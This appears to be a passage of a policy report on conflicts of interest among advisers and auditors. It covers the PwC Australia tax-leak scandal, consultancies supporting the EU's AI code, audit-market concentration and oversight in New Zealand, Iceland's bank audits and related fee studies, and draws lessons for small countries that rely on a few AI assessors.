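The government announced the law in its budget on 12 May 2015. In the days before, PwC partner Paul McNab was marketing the firm's help with it. He said that Collins was "working behind the scenes" with a few people at the Treasury, but that confidentiality agreements unfortunately prevented Collins from discussing the details. McNab was using the agreement as proof of access. PwC could have gained from Collins's membership of the group even if he had never told his colleagues anything.

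The best-documented breach concerns the law's start date, which the public draft gave as 1 January 2016. There were rumours that the Treasury would delay it. On 5 August 2015, Collins confirmed the January date in an email to two internal mailing lists. The same day, McNab wrote to at least one multinational that January "remains likely", and a second client also received confirmation. Nobody told these clients that the information was confidential.

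Anyone could read the start date in the draft, but PwC gained certainty that the date would hold. That mattered because a company that expects a deadline to slip will put off paying for advice. In January 2016, McNab told Seymour that the team had been "aggressive" in urging companies to act early, "heavily helped by the accuracy of the intelligence" from Collins. Seymour wrote back to congratulate the team on its "market hustle".

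The Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee concluded that the breach put A$180 million of tax a year at risk and earned PwC at least A$2.5 million for the first stage of its work. PwC Australia denies that Australia lost revenue. It found no evidence that its staff had used confidential information to design the tax structures they sold, since they designed them after the draft law became public. It also quotes Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior ATO official, as saying that "Australia did not lose money" as a result of the breach.

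These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because tax can be at risk without being lost. PwC itself says that two multinationals adopted one of its structures and unwound it after the ATO objected in September 2016. The ATO protected the revenue, and PwC's restraint had little to do with it. But the evidence that information about timing was leaked is much stronger than the evidence that secret information helped PwC design ways around the law.

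Some partners shared papers for more innocent reasons. Partners forwarded draft OECD reports to colleagues to collect comments for the Treasury, and in 2017 another partner sent a colleague papers from a taskforce on the black economy to get an opinion. These partners still broke their promises, but a specialist in a large firm is useful partly because she can ask other specialists, which a personal promise of silence prevents. A government that wants a firm's collective knowledge needs an agreement that covers everyone who will see the papers.

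### How the leak came out

The ATO found the leak while investigating companies' attempts to avoid the new law. It noticed these attempts in April 2016 and later sent the Big Four formal demands for documents. PwC withheld many of its documents, claiming that they contained confidential legal advice. In late 2017, officials read the documents they had and found the first hints that Collins had broken his agreement.

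Secrecy rules then kept the ATO from giving the Treasury specifics, so in 2018 it expressed only "general concerns". Collins signed his third agreement that February, months after the first hints. In March the ATO gave selected documents to the federal police, and about a year later the two agencies concluded that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. In July 2020 the ATO referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents. The board opened investigations into him in January 2021 and into PwC two months later.

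PwC had its own chances to find the problem. In 2017 its risk staff came across an email in which Collins described a meeting with the Board of Taxation, a government advisory body. The email ended "No need to share this because all supposed to be secret". When asked about it, Collins said he had signed no confidentiality agreement for that meeting. This appears to have been true, but nobody looked for agreements covering other meetings. In 2019 the ATO raised its concerns with the firm, but the risk staff wrongly believed that colleagues had reviewed the emails thoroughly in 2017. PwC's in-house lawyers found the 2013 agreements in March 2021, after the Tax Practitioners Board had told the firm that it was under investigation.

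The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) announced its findings on 23 January 2023, more than seven years after the August 2015 email. It deregistered Collins for two years because he had failed to act with integrity. It also found that PwC had failed to manage conflicts of interest and ordered the firm to improve its training and procedures.

At first the consequences for PwC were modest. In March 2023 Seymour, by then chief executive, described the affair as a "perception issue". On 2 May a Senate committee published 144 pages of redacted PwC emails, which the board had supplied in answer to a senator's question. Seymour stood down as chief executive six days later. On 24 May the Treasury referred the matter to the police, and by the end of the month PwC had put nine partners on leave. The board had already sanctioned the firm, but the emails showed the public that several partners had taken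 part.

The committee accused PwC of a deliberate cover-up, citing its privilege claims and its failure to report the breach. PwC says it never used privilege to withhold the emails that exposed the leak. Even if that is true, thousands of disputed privilege claims probably slowed the officials searching for those emails.

### Which control failed

The confidentiality agreements were clear enough about what Collins could not do. But each was a personal promise, and the firm kept no central register of them, so its lawyers and risk staff did not know which partners owed confidentiality to whom. A register would have helped the 2017 inquiry, which would have needed only to look up Collins's name. It would have done less to stop colleagues who knew the material was secret and used it anyway. The Tax Practitioners Board (2025) found that sharing confidential "intelligence" was widespread in the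 tax and legal division, despite repeated reminders from PwC partners that it was confidential.

The government's confidentiality arrangements were also loose. The Board of Taxation had only asked Collins by email to keep his participation confidential. In January 2017 the Treasury sent out a revised draft of another tax law and asked recipients to limit its circulation, but gave them no agreement to sign. PwC later could not determine whether some disclosures were breaches, because it could not tell what the partner had promised.

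PwC hardly separated the people who helped write the rules from those who sold advice on them. Collins led the practice that sold the advice, and McNab was a colleague on the same mailing lists. PwC's policies required partners to identify and reduce conflicts of interest, but apparently nobody noticed a conflict when Collins and Bersten forwarded their unsigned agreements to Seymour in 2013.

The firm's auditors worked under tighter rules. PwC had asked the businessman Ziggy Switkowski to review its culture, and he thought its assurance business appeared to "substantially model best practice", according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). Outside inspectors check the assurance business's independence controls. PwC therefore knew how to manage conflicts of interest, but had not applied the same discipline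 to partners who advised the government.

Detection failed for longest, but the lack of separation was the more basic failure. It meant that only a written promise kept government secrets from the sales team, which made detection necessary. It also gave Seymour, the person best placed to stop the practice, a reason not to. He ran the tax business when the leaks happened, and as chief executive he later helped direct the firm's response to the investigation.

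The threat of losing government work should have been a strong deterrent. When the board announced its findings, PwC had 188 federal contracts worth an estimated A$506.7 million. A leak that brought in A$2.5 million in fees would lose the firm money on average if the chance of losing all those contracts exceeded about 0.5% (2.5/506.7). With ten times the fees, the threshold would still be only 5%. The comparison is rough because it uses revenue instead of profit and the contracts ran for different periods, but it suggests that the firm had good reason to police its partners. Individual partners had different incentives, because those who won clients could take the credit while the whole partnership shared the risk.

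That deterrent would be weaker in a small country. Australia could stop giving work to PwC because other large firms could replace it. If a government had only four qualified AI assessors, the firms would know that it would lose a quarter of them by excluding one.

Separating teams within a firm is also less reliable than it seems. Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026) reports that staff at KPMG Australia gave sensitive information about Optus, a telecommunications company, to colleagues bidding to audit its rival Telstra. This happened after KPMG had seen the PwC affair unfold. An AI assessor that tests two competing banks faces the same temptation and probably has far fewer staff to divide into separate teams.

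### Sanctions, a sale and slow reform

PwC named eight partners, including Seymour, and removed them in July 2023, according to InDaily Queensland's *The world ‘deserves the truth’ behind PwC scandal* (2024). PwC had given the Senate committee the names of 63 people who had received at least one email with confidential information, but asked it not to publish them. The committee agreed, partly because being on a mailing list does not prove wrongdoing. In June 2024 the committee urged PwC to name everyone involved.

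In September 2025 the Tax Practitioners Board deregistered Seymour and barred him from reapplying for four years. It found that he had allowed the culture of sharing secrets or failed to recognise it. The professional body Chartered Accountants ANZ suspended and fined him, though he maintains that the board's findings were wrong (The Nightly, *Former PwC boss suspended, fined by accountants’ peak body over tax leaks*). Police searched PwC's Sydney office in November 2024 (Free Malaysia Today, *Police search PwC’s Sydney office amid tax scandal investigation*, 2024), and their inquiry was still open in mid-2025.

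PwC first promised to run its government work as a separate business inside the firm. Instead, on 8 November 2023, it sold its federal and state government consulting business to the investment firm Allegro Funds, which turned it into a new company, Scyne Advisory. PwC agreed not to compete for most general government work for five years, with exceptions such as audits. It also agreed to stop bidding for new federal contracts from April 2024, a pause that lasted until July 2025. The Australian Department of Finance emphasises that the pause was a mutual agreement to give PwC time to change, not a ban.

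The sale of PwC's government consulting business was a drastic step, but it would not have prevented the original leak. Collins worked in tax, not in that business, and he joined the Treasury's group as an invited expert, outside any procurement process. If PwC had sold the business in 2012, he could still have joined the group and emailed McNab.

Other changes address the problem more directly. Under the board's order, PwC had to maintain a register of confidentiality agreements, and a senior executive had to report every six months on partners' participation in confidential tax consultations. The government added a supplier code of conduct and contract clauses that require suppliers to disclose significant events. The scandal also led to new breach-reporting rules for tax agents, according to Accountants Daily. A duty to report is most useful where outsiders are unlikely to find a breach.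 An AI regulator without the ATO's power to demand internal emails might never have learned of PwC's breach.

Broader reform has been slow. The Treasury first consulted on the regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in May 2024. In February 2026, in a response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Treasury (2026) set out the government's position that it would "continue to consider these matters". It then published an options paper that summer, described by Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, and took comments until 12 August. The options include:

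- structural separation, which would force firms to split their audit and consulting operations
- operational separation, which would stop a firm from selling audit and non-audit services to the same client
- a cap of 400 partners per firm, down from 1,000
- compulsory rotation of audit firms every two decades.

Jha notes that many recommendations from the earlier inquiries have still not been implemented. The first two options could reduce self-review in company audits, but neither would clearly have separated Collins from McNab. Both men gave tax advice, so a split between audit and consulting would probably have left them on the same side.

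The PwC affair is therefore strong evidence of leaking but weak evidence of the other two harms. The board and the Senate committee criticised Collins for leaking information from the Treasury's meetings. They did not find that he had weakened the law or complicated it to create work for PwC. The case also did not involve PwC auditing anyone against rules it had helped to write.

### The contractors behind the EU's AI code

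The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code and also sought outside experts to support them. The contract for this support went to Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian consultancy in the Accenture group; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

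The experts wrote the rules. They were unpaid, most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and they could adopt a rule even if most participants in the consultation opposed it. The Commission's AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice. Kroet says only that the contractors' job was to support the drafting.

Support staff can still influence a text. The first public consultation drew 427 submissions, and anyone who sorted or summarised them helped to decide which objections the drafters noticed. If the contractors did this kind of work, they had some influence even without drafting, but they had very little if they only booked meetings and took minutes. The Commission could settle much of the argument over the conflict by publishing a list of their tasks.

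In June 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the AI assistant Copilot in French companies, and it received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year drafting began. Intellera's parent, Accenture, earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The groups did not allege such ties at CEPS.

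The groups relied on the Commission's own tender, which ruled out conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". Under this wording, the Commission could accept that a consultancy had an interest and still decide that it would not affect the work. The groups believed that a vested commercial interest should be enough to reject a bidder. That standard is independence in appearance, and it would not require the Commission to predict how the bidder would behave.

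It is unclear whether Accenture's alleged interest favours light or complicated rules, since it could plausibly gain from either. A consultancy that installs Copilot might want light rules so that its clients keep buying, while one that sells compliance advice might prefer long and complicated rules. The complaint therefore gives a reason to worry that contractors influence rules, but it does not show that a contractor changed any particular rule.

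In a separate report published in April 2025, the same groups claimed that big technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. The Commission denied that these companies had more access than others. Developers did have their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants met the experts mainly in large plenary sessions. But the AI Act gives developers a special role in drawing up such codes, and their access is not evidence either way about whether the contractors misused theirs.

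### No known answer from the Commission or the Ombudsman

No public answer from the Commission about the contractors has come to light, nor has any decision by the Ombudsman on the complaint. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not responded to the groups' earlier criticism when they prepared their complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three continuing AI-related inquiries that the Ombudsman described in May 2026. They concern the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the code. The last matches a separate complaint from a member of the European Parliament, which led to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

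The groups had a precedent in the Ombudsman's 2020 warning about giving policy contracts to companies with a vested interest in the market concerned. The warning was probably about the BlackRock case, in which the Commission had hired an arm of the investment company to study environmental and social rules for banks. Keating reports in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman found the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest, and called for new procurement guidelines.

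The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, so even a quick decision by the Ombudsman would have come late. The Ombudsman's recommendations are also not binding. A small government that hires its only available experts has the same timing problem, because by the time anyone examines the conflict, the firm has done the work and the rules may be in force.

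There is no evidence of a leak in the European case. The Commission published three successive drafts, so the contractors had much less inside information to sell than Collins did. Nor has anyone shown that Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS went on to assess a developer against the code. The AI Act sets independence conditions for the certifiers of some high-risk AI products, but the code does not cover those products.

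### Do governments need practitioners' knowledge?

Officials have a good reason to consult firms despite these risks. When the Tax Practitioners Board sanctioned Collins, its then chair, Ian Klug, said that practitioners join confidential talks on law reform "to share their wisdom and experience". An official who has never arranged a multinational's taxes may not foresee how its advisers will respond to a new law. An official who has never tested a loan model may require a test that nobody can perform because the bank does not record applicants' ethnicity or disability. In a country with only a few AI assessors, everyone with this knowledge may work for firms that hope to sell audits.

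But rule-makers who need practitioners' knowledge do not necessarily have to consult them in secret. The OECD's tax project received more than 1,400 submissions, totalling about 12,000 pages, and streamed its eleven public consultations live. Practitioners could contribute there without learning much that their competitors could not. The drawback of open consultation is that tax advisers are unlikely to describe their clients' favourite loopholes in public. It is hard to say whether advisers are franker in private, and the PwC record contains no example of Collins revealing a weakness that the Treasury would otherwise have missed.

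Secrecy is also easier to justify for tax laws than for most AI rules. Companies that hear early about a law against tax avoidance may rearrange their affairs to escape it, whereas a bank that hears early that it will have to compare its error rates for men and women may fix its loan model before the rule takes effect, which is what the government wanted. Rules that rely on hidden test questions are an exception, because a firm that had seen the questions could coach its clients. A government could have someone with no clients keep those questions secret and publish the rest of its drafts.

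Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU code, and most of them worked at institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. A small country could likewise look abroad for someone who understands AI testing and has no local clients. It would probably have to pay, since drafting rules for a market of half a million people is less attractive than drafting them for the EU. A foreign expert may also miss local facts, such as which software most of the country's clinics use, but local firms can supply those facts in public written comments.

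Publishing draft rules does little to stop a firm from shaping them. If a local assessor proposes a compulsory test that only it can perform, its competitors may object, but in a market of four assessors they may stay quiet because they hope to sell a similar test themselves. The government needs at least one adviser who can tell it that a cheaper test would do, and it needs to know who is paying the others. Collins signed three confidentiality agreements with the Treasury between 2013 and 2018. The Treasury could also have asked him which companies he was advising on the same laws and left him out of discussions that affected those companies.

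## Company auditing in New Zealand and Iceland

The Australian and European cases concerned firms that helped write rules. Company auditing offers better evidence on firms that advise and audit the same client, because listed companies disclose what they pay their auditors and researchers have studied those fees for decades. New Zealand, with just over five million people, has relied on a few large audit firms since the late 1980s. Iceland had about 320,000 people in October 2008, when its three biggest banks, audited by two firms between them, failed within days of each other.

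### New Zealand's four large firms

The Financial Markets Authority (FMA) oversees the auditors of New Zealand's listed companies, banks, insurers and some other financial businesses. The FMA's *Trends in audit quality* (2025) counts 130 domestic licensed auditors in 12 registered firms on 30 June 2025, down from 138 auditors in 14 firms in 2021. The stock exchange had 202 listed companies, and the whole regulated market comprised 1,022 audits.

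Most of the listed companies use one of the Big Four. PwC's *Audit transparency report 2025* (2025) puts the firm's share of the NZX50, an index of 50 leading listed companies, at between 26% and 28% in 2024 and 2025. For a breakdown of all four firms, Rainsbury, Hay and Van Dyk, in *The Impact of Audit Quality Reviews on Audit fees of New Zealand*, give figures for 103 listed companies in 2016:

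| Audit firm | Companies audited | Share of audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 41 | 33.5% |
| KPMG | 21 | 22.8% |
| Deloitte | 18 | 16.1% |
| EY | 16 | 25.1% |
| All others | 7 | 2.4% |

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. New Zealand's 2016 fee shares give about 2,530, so its market for auditing listed companies was about as concentrated as one split equally among four firms. American competition authorities have treated markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

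A single client can matter a great deal to an auditor in a market this size. KPMG's share of fees fell from 51.1% in 2009 to 22.8% in 2016, largely because it lost the NZ$3 million audit of Fletcher Building to EY. That audit cost about ten times as much as the average Big Four audit. An auditor has a strong reason not to upset a client that large, even if it sells the client no advice.

Banks have even less choice, because three of the Big Four audit most of them. A bank that wants a different experienced auditor may have only two candidates, and one or both may already be advising it. New Zealand does not require companies to change audit firms. In *Time for a change*, Regan (2024) counted 30 NZX50 companies that had kept the same firm for at least a decade.

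Regulation seems to have driven some small firms out. Rainsbury and colleagues report that this market had 40 firms when New Zealand introduced licensing under a 2011 law, and 19 in 2017–18. The FMA's explanation was that some firms could not meet the rotation requirements or provide the two partners that each audit needed. PwC can easily meet the two-partner requirement, which excludes any firm with only one qualified partner. The number of firms has since fallen to 12, partly because the FMA's *Trends in audit quality* (2024) counts two brands with five separate licences as two firms.

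Legal liability may be another reason small firms stay away. When an auditor is one of several parties that caused an investor's loss, New Zealand law can hold the auditor liable for all of it, and auditors of regulated companies cannot limit this liability by contract. *Capital markets reforms phase two discussion document*, issued by the business ministry (MBIE) in July 2026, sets out the argument that this exposure makes insurance expensive and discourages small and medium-sized firms from competing for bigger contracts. The ministry asked for evidence and did not treat the argument as proven. The same question would arise for AI assessors, since a four-person firm may be able to test a bank's loan model but unable to insure itself against liability for the bank's losses.

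New Zealand also licenses auditors based in Australia under a mutual recognition agreement. They add to the supply of auditors, but the FMA relies mainly on Australian oversight and does not routinely inspect their audit files as it does those of domestic firms. In 2024–25, the FMA cancelled the licence of one Australian-based auditor who had not obtained enough evidence that a client's investments existed or were worth what the client claimed.

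### The 1989 mergers

In 1989, two international mergers reduced the world's eight large accounting networks to six. Deloitte Haskins & Sells joined Touche Ross, and Ernst & Whinney joined Arthur Young. *The effect of accounting firm mergers on the market for audit services* (Baskerville-Morley and Hay, 2006) examines the results in New Zealand. It uses data on 2,485 audits of listed companies from 1985 to 2001, including 251 changes of auditor, and interviews with 40 partners, most of them retired.

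Market concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of audit fees, rose from 1,846 in 1988 to 2,615 in 1991. It fell to 1,985 by 1995, while Price Waterhouse and Arthur Andersen, which had no office in New Zealand in the 1980s, were expanding there. The index reached 2,700 in 1998, when Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand. Andersen disappeared a few years later when its global network collapsed.

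Baskerville-Morley and Hay tested for price changes indirectly, by looking at which firms won new work. The merged firms should have attracted more clients if they had cut their prices and fewer if they had raised them. If all the large firms had colluded to charge more, clients should have moved to small firms. The merged firms' share of switching and newly listed clients went from 42% in 1985–88 to 41% in 1989–93, and the small firms' share went from 13% to 16%. Neither change was statistically significant.

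This is moderately good evidence against a large price rise, but it cannot rule out a small one. Only 49 clients switched or newly listed in 1989–93, and companies change auditors for many reasons besides price. Total fees fell from NZ$42.6 million in 1989 to NZ$22.8 million in 1993, but demand for audits had probably weakened after the 1987 stock market crash.

The clearest effect was on the partners. By 1993 the merged Deloitte firm had 66 partners, down from 149 in its two predecessors, and only 13 of the 83 from Touche Ross remained. Ernst & Young went from 130 partners to 94. Baskerville-Morley and Hay conclude that the partners who stayed gained by sharing the income among fewer people. Some of those who left joined or founded smaller firms, so the market kept some of their skills, but few of the smaller firms competed to audit listed companies.

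New Zealand's partners had little say in this. Two local firms had recently collapsed after losing their international networks, so refusing a merger looked dangerous. A small country that relies on local offices of global networks, as Malta did and Singapore partly does, can lose an assessor because of a deal made in New York or London. It can also gain one, as New Zealand did when Andersen arrived.

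A merger between audit firms reduces the choice of independent auditors more than a closure does. In the four-firm example, 31% of deployers had at most one eligible auditor, and losing one firm raises that to 50%. If two firms merge instead, the new firm inherits the ties of both, so its chance of being free of ties falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the share of deployers with at most one eligible auditor rises to 62.5%. The merged firm might audit better than either predecessor, but fewer deployers could use it.

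### Cheap audits and profitable advice

One worry about combining advice with auditing is that a firm could sell the audit below cost, expecting to make the money back on advice. It would then have a strong reason to keep the client happy. Dunmore and Shao (2006), in *Audit and Non‐Audit Fees*, tested this with 2002 data on New Zealand's listed companies.

Their argument applies to "tied" work, meaning advice that usually goes to whichever firm does the audit. If an auditor expects NZ$50,000 of profit from tied work, competition for the audit should lower its audit fee by that amount. Dunmore and Shao tested this prediction with a model of audit fees and found no significant sign of a discount. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out plausible values for the effect, so it is stronger evidence than a null result from a study too small to detect a discount.

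They also show how easily such research can go wrong. When they scaled the non-audit fees differently and used a conventional control for subsidiaries, they found a significant positive link between audit and non-audit fees, which they regard as spurious. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that companies that buy advice also pay for more thorough audits.

The study covers a single year and deals with the price of audits rather than their honesty. A firm that charges full price for an audit can still fear losing a consulting contract. The result removes one reason for concern about auditors who also advise their clients, but these auditors can still end up reviewing their own work, and they still want to win future contracts.

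New Zealand's large firms now appear to sell much less advice to the companies they audit. In Rainsbury and colleagues' sample from 2009 to 2016, the average company paid its auditor NZ$306,402 for the audit and NZ$137,229 for non-audit services, or about 45 cents for every dollar of audit fees. Young and Fyers (2020), in *Auditing the auditors*, found almost NZ$10 million of non-audit fees in the latest annual reports of more than 120 listed companies. In 2024 and 2025, PwC earned 2 cents in non-assurance fees per dollar of audit fees from its public-interest clients, a ratio it describes as typical of the market. The definitions differ because some non-audit services are a form of assurance, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

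Investors can now see more easily what New Zealand companies pay their audit firms. *Disclosure of Fees for Audit Firms' Services* (2023), issued by the XRB, the country's accounting standard setter, requires more detailed disclosure of these fees for accounting periods starting in 2024 or later.

PwC still sells advice in New Zealand. Audits bring in only about a quarter of its revenue there, and nearly all of its advice must go to organisations other than its public-interest audit clients. A market with four large firms can therefore keep advice and auditing separate client by client.

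### Who paid for inspections of auditors

The FMA began reviewing samples of audit files in 2013, and the audit firms pay for the reviews. Rainsbury and colleagues compared the audit fees their 103 listed companies paid in 2009–2011 with those they paid in 2013–2016. They tracked the same companies over time and adjusted for factors including size, complexity, debt and losses. They estimate that audit fees rose by 9.5% overall after the reviews began.

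Fees rose by about 15% for companies with below-median assets and by 18% for the smallest quarter, but there was no statistically significant increase for the larger half. This is probably because some of the extra work is the same for every audit. Twenty more hours of documentation add 10% to a 200-hour audit but only 1% to a 2,000-hour one. Big clients may also be better at refusing to pay more.

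The overall figure of 9.5% calls for some caution because every listed company came under the new regime, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The model also does not adjust separately for inflation, which at 1.6% a year would have raised prices by about 7% between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second. But inflation affects large and small companies alike, so it cannot explain why only the small ones paid significantly more.

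Oversight had increased audit fees, but 66 of the 103 people in the industry who answered the question in a 2015 FMA survey thought it had not increased them at all. A government that inspects its AI assessors should expect the cost to burden a village clinic more than a national bank, and should not rely on the assessors to report this.

From 2013 to 2016, the FMA judged that 16 of the 47 listed-company audit files it reviewed needed significant improvement. In 2024–25 it rated 5 of 14 files non-compliant, compared with 5 of 19 the year before. The samples are small and the FMA deliberately includes risky audits, so these results are a poor guide to the average audit or to the trend. But they show that inspectors can find inadequate work in a market where the auditors are well known and the firms belong to global networks.

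### Auditors chosen by the Auditor-General

In New Zealand's public sector, by contrast, the Auditor-General, an officer of Parliament, is by law the auditor of every public entity, including government departments, councils, hospitals and state schools. There are more than 3,000 public entities, too many for one office to audit alone, so the Auditor-General appoints an auditor for each, either from Audit New Zealand, which is part of the Auditor-General's organisation, or from a private firm. Private auditors work on the Auditor-General's behalf.

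A council cannot choose a lenient auditor or dismiss one that reports an embarrassing problem. The council still pays the audit fee, which it normally negotiates with the auditor, and the Auditor-General can set the fee if they fail to agree. The Auditor-General also restricts the other work that appointed auditors may do for the bodies they audit. These arrangements remove much of a council's power to intimidate its auditor, though an auditor may still want to please a council that could become an advisory client after the appointment ends.

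The Auditor-General's office reviews the work of private firms in this system, and the FMA may examine those audits that also fall under financial markets law. In the year to June 2025, the two bodies jointly reviewed one file of a PwC partner who holds an appointment in this system.

The arrangement suits a small country because it needs no new audit firms. The same PwC partner can audit a listed company that chose her and a public body to which the Auditor-General appointed her. But the Auditor-General draws on the same limited pool of firms as companies do. If three of the four large firms advise a city council on its computer systems, the Auditor-General can choose only from the fourth, Audit New Zealand and perhaps a few smaller firms. Audit New Zealand is then an important reserve, and a state with no AI testers of its own would lack such a reserve.

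The system shows that a small country can take the choice of auditor away from auditees and still use private firms. None of the fee studies compares audits under these appointments with audits by firms that the auditee chose, so they do not measure how much better the audits are as a result.

### Iceland's bank auditors

PwC's Icelandic firm audited two of Iceland's three big banks, Glitnir and Landsbanki, and KPMG's audited the third, Kaupthing. By the end of 2007 the three banks' combined assets were around nine times the country's annual output, so two local audit firms were responsible for checking banks the state could not afford to rescue.

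Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission in December 2008. In its April 2010 report, the commission concluded that the banks' auditors had not performed their duties adequately when they audited the 2007 accounts and reviewed the 2008 half-year accounts. It particularly criticised their work on the value of loans to the banks' largest customers, the treatment of shares held by employees, and loans the banks had made to finance purchases of their own shares.

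When a bank lends investors money to buy its own shares, the danger is that the bank looks safer than it is. Suppose a bank has 100 million in capital, which absorbs its losses, and lends an investor 25 million to buy new shares in the bank. Its capital appears to rise to 125 million. If the shares are the only security for the loan and their price collapses, the investor does not repay, and the extra 25 million disappears just when the bank needs it. The commission estimated that more than a quarter of the three banks' capital in mid-2008 was financed in this general way.

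The commission criticized the quality of the audits, but its findings do not establish that consulting fees or personal ties caused the failures. An auditor might accept an inflated loan value because it fears losing the client, also advises the client, or lacks the time or skill to challenge the bank's figures.

The lawsuits do not settle the question either. In 2010 Glitnir's winding-up board sued PwC and the bank's former owners and managers in New York for US$2 billion. The court dismissed the case that December because it belonged in Iceland, without deciding whether PwC had audited properly. Landsbanki's estate later brought claims against PwC too. This section does not establish how those claims ended, so they are not evidence for or against the audits.

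Iceland's small size made it hard for the state to find investigators. KPMG withdrew from an early examination of Glitnir because of its connections to the bank's largest shareholder. The state prosecutor stood aside from the banking cases because his son ran Exista, the largest shareholder in Kaupthing. When the government first advertised for a special prosecutor, nobody applied. It eventually appointed the sheriff of a small town and hired Eva Joly, a Norwegian-born French magistrate, as an adviser.

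Complaints about weak bank audits also arose in Britain and the United States, which had many more accountants to choose from than Iceland did. In 2011 a House of Lords committee criticised British bank auditors for complacency before the financial crisis. In 2015 Ernst & Young paid US$10 million to settle a New York lawsuit over its audits of Lehman Brothers, though the settlement is not a finding of fault.

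More than 60 New Zealand finance companies collapsed between 2006 and 2012, and the Registrar of Companies complained that many of their audits had lacked rigour. These companies were much smaller than Iceland's banks, and oversight of auditors was weaker then than it is now.

The Icelandic case is therefore much better evidence about investigations than about audits. Britain and the United States could find investigators with no family or business connection to the banks, while Iceland had to search hard and bring in help from abroad. A small country that discovers a bad AI audit could have the same problem. If the only firms in the country able to examine a failed triage system are the assessor that approved it and three others that compete or work with that assessor, the health ministry may need to know in advance whom it would call from abroad.

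Most of the credit models that FMA came across in its recent reviews of New Zealand banks belonged to overseas parent companies, which built, maintained and checked them. The banks' New Zealand auditors could therefore rely on colleagues abroad for some of the testing, although FMA listed the use of other auditors among the areas that needed more attention. Iceland's banks lacked this advantage because they had their headquarters in Reykjavik, and local firms led the group audits.

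### Higher fees and leniency in Norway

In *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, Hope and Langli (2010) examined whether auditors of private companies in Norway were more lenient with valuable clients. Investors rarely sued auditors there, and a mistake at an unlisted company was unlikely to make the news. Any such leniency should therefore be easier to find in Norway than among listed American companies, whose auditors face greater risks of lawsuits and bad publicity.

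Large, complex companies take more work to audit, so a high fee alone is not a sign of dependence. Researchers therefore estimate what a company of a given size, complexity and risk would normally pay, and measure how far the actual fee exceeds it. They can then test whether auditors that earn unusually high fees are less likely to include warnings in their reports, for example about a company's ability to stay in business. Hope and Langli found no sign that higher fees made auditors more lenient.

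The Norwegian result is evidence against the idea that money from a client automatically corrupts its auditor. Professional habits, the threat of losing a licence and ordinary honesty may all restrain auditors even when lawsuits do not. The result also counts against banning all advice to audit clients on the ground that fees always make auditors lenient.

But the study measured only whether auditors issued the right warning about a company's survival, and an auditor who does so can still accept a doubtful valuation elsewhere in the accounts. A high fee is also a different threat from self-review. And Norway had many more auditors than a small country has AI assessors, so losing one client would rarely have threatened an audit firm's survival. The result applies best to a deployer that pays its AI assessor well for an audit and buys nothing else from it. It is weaker evidence about an assessor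 that designed the deployer's controls or depends on the deployer for half its income.

### Does advising a client improve the audit?

The main argument for letting auditors advise their clients is that they learn about the clients by doing so. For example, a firm that has helped a hospital install triage software knows that nurses there record ambulance arrivals differently from walk-in patients, so it will check those records first when it audits the software. An assessor new to the hospital may need weeks to notice the difference, or may miss it. The firm that knows the hospital might also finish sooner and charge less, which matters where skilled people are scarce.

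Rainsbury and colleagues discuss the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Discovery depends on the auditor's competence, and reporting depends on their independence. Advising a client may make an auditor more likely to discover a breach but less likely to report it, so the overall effect on audit quality depends on which changes more.

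Suppose an auditor that does no advisory work for a client has a 60% chance of finding a given fault and, if it finds the fault, a 90% chance of reporting it. The chance that it does both is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If advisory work raises the chance of finding the fault to 75%, the auditor is more likely to find and report it as long as the chance of reporting stays above 54/75 = 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest loss of independence does not necessarily make an audit worse.

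However, the average can hide the faults that matter most. Suppose a system has ten faults, two of them caused by advice from one of two auditors. The auditor that gave no advice finds 60% of the faults and reports 90% of those, or 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.4 on average. The auditor that advised the client finds 75% and reports 90% of those it did not cause, but never reports the two it did. It therefore also reports 8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 5.4 on average. If its advice was about how to stop a loan model from discriminating, the other faults it reports do not help an applicant who was refused because of that discrimination.

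The New Zealand and Norwegian studies test only parts of this argument. Hope and Langli's result suggests that high fees need not make auditors report less, which supports allowing advice, but they did not test whether advice helps auditors discover more. Dunmore and Shao found no discount from expected advisory profits. Their result is only weak evidence on whether auditors learn from advice, because a firm could learn from it and keep the savings. Iceland's auditors had audited the banks for years, but that did not ensure that they challenged the value of the largest loans.

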